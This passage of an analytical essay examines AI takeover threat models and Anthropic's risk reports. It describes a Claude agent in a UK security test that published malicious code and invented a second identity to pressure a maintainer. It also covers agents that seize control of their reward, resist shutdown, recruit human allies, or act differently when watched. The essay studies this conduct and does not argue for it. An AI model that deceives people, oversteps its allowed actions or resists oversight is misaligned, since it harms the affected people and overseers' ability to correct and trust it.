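But the takeover he describes also requires the system to predict how people would react. In another lecture, he said that an AI system could recruit human allies, exploit conflicts between people and create confusion about who was responsible while a government tried to shut it down. A system could hardly learn to do all this by trial and error, because it would have to succeed on one of its first attempts.

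His main example has the same two parts. In a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent published malicious code to complete its challenge. When the software's maintainer got in its way, the agent created a second identity, posing as a user, to argue that its request was reasonable. Training that rewards success could explain why the agent kept trying to get past the maintainer. But it also had to know something about people to expect that an apparently independent user would be persuasive. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of the 43 runs, with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off.

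Cohen's worry is also about rewards. He argues that training an agent to maximize long-term reward gives it an incentive to take complete control of that reward if it can confidently do so, which would mean blocking human control. To be confident, the agent has to judge whether it would succeed, so this argument again involves prediction. Byrnes shares the concern about training on outcomes, but thinks that imitation still restrains language models.

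Thorstad's doubts are about goals. He accepts that developers will sometimes reward the wrong thing and that agents will learn goals nobody intended. But he denies that anyone has shown these errors will become large enough for an agent to accept disempowering humanity to achieve its goals. To illustrate, he told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons.

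This is good evidence that the model understands why the plan is wrong, but weaker evidence that this understanding would guide its actions.

### What Anthropic's risk reports argue

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it couldn't do serious harm, because it wouldn't choose to, or because it isn't built in a way that would lead it to. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues call what a model can do its capability and what it tends to choose its propensity. The third argument would be about the model's architecture.

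Anthropic has relied on the first two. In its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) was moderately confident that the model had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals and couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without being caught. In February 2026, it made similar arguments about Claude Opus 4.6, adding that the model's training tasks were generally too narrow to reward power-seeking directly. The point about narrow tasks concerns propensity, and it is strongest on the optimization reading, because such tasks give an agent little practice at gaining power. But an agent with broad knowledge could still see where power would help.

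Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately. Most of the others concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether safeguards would limit the damage. The eight do not include a claim that the models lack a planner or a world model.

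The closest thing to an argument from architecture concerns opaque reasoning, meaning reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) examines it alongside secret keeping and the ability to act carefully and decisively. If a model can't plan much without writing, its overseers have a better chance of seeing a dangerous plan. This is relevant to the search reading, but it is about how much a model can reason without writing, not whether it searches at all.

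The August report calls severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere and has escaped notice "very unlikely". It supports this with four arguments for weaker claims, two for "unlikely" and two for "somewhat unlikely". Several weak arguments can together make a strong case if they would fail for different reasons. But experience with earlier models and the tests before release both depend partly on how models behave when people are watching. A model that foresaw what its overseers would do with the results could make both misleading.

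Experience with earlier models is still better evidence than a test of familiar situations. Many months of public use will include many situations unlike anything in training, so a strong tendency to resist shutdown should have shown up in some of them. This argument is weaker if a new model foresees consequences much better than the old one did. The limitations listed in the August report include sudden changes in capabilities and tendencies, and the possibility that models notice tests more often than Anthropic believes.

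Incidents have already changed Anthropic's risk assessment. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company attributed the UK test and three other incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. Anthropic had become less certain of how the models would behave, though it had learned nothing new about how they were built.

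Outsiders can't easily check such judgments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the August report's section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but the reviewers had only the report to work from. They would have needed to run experiments on the model to find out whether its predictions guide its choices.

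### Two mistakes to avoid

An assessor who finds no planner in an agent's code can't conclude that the agent won't resist shutdown. In the invented example, the agent that acts from habit resists 11 times in 1,000. A language-model agent could resist much more often, because it can plan without any planner in its code.

The opposite mistake is to treat a world model as a sign of danger in itself. Almost every useful language model can predict what happens to a process after someone stops it, so testing for a world model wouldn't help anyone decide which ones to deploy. The test would also flag the predictor that checks the database agent's commands. If a developer responded by removing that predictor's knowledge of shutdown, it could no longer detect commands that prevent shutdown.
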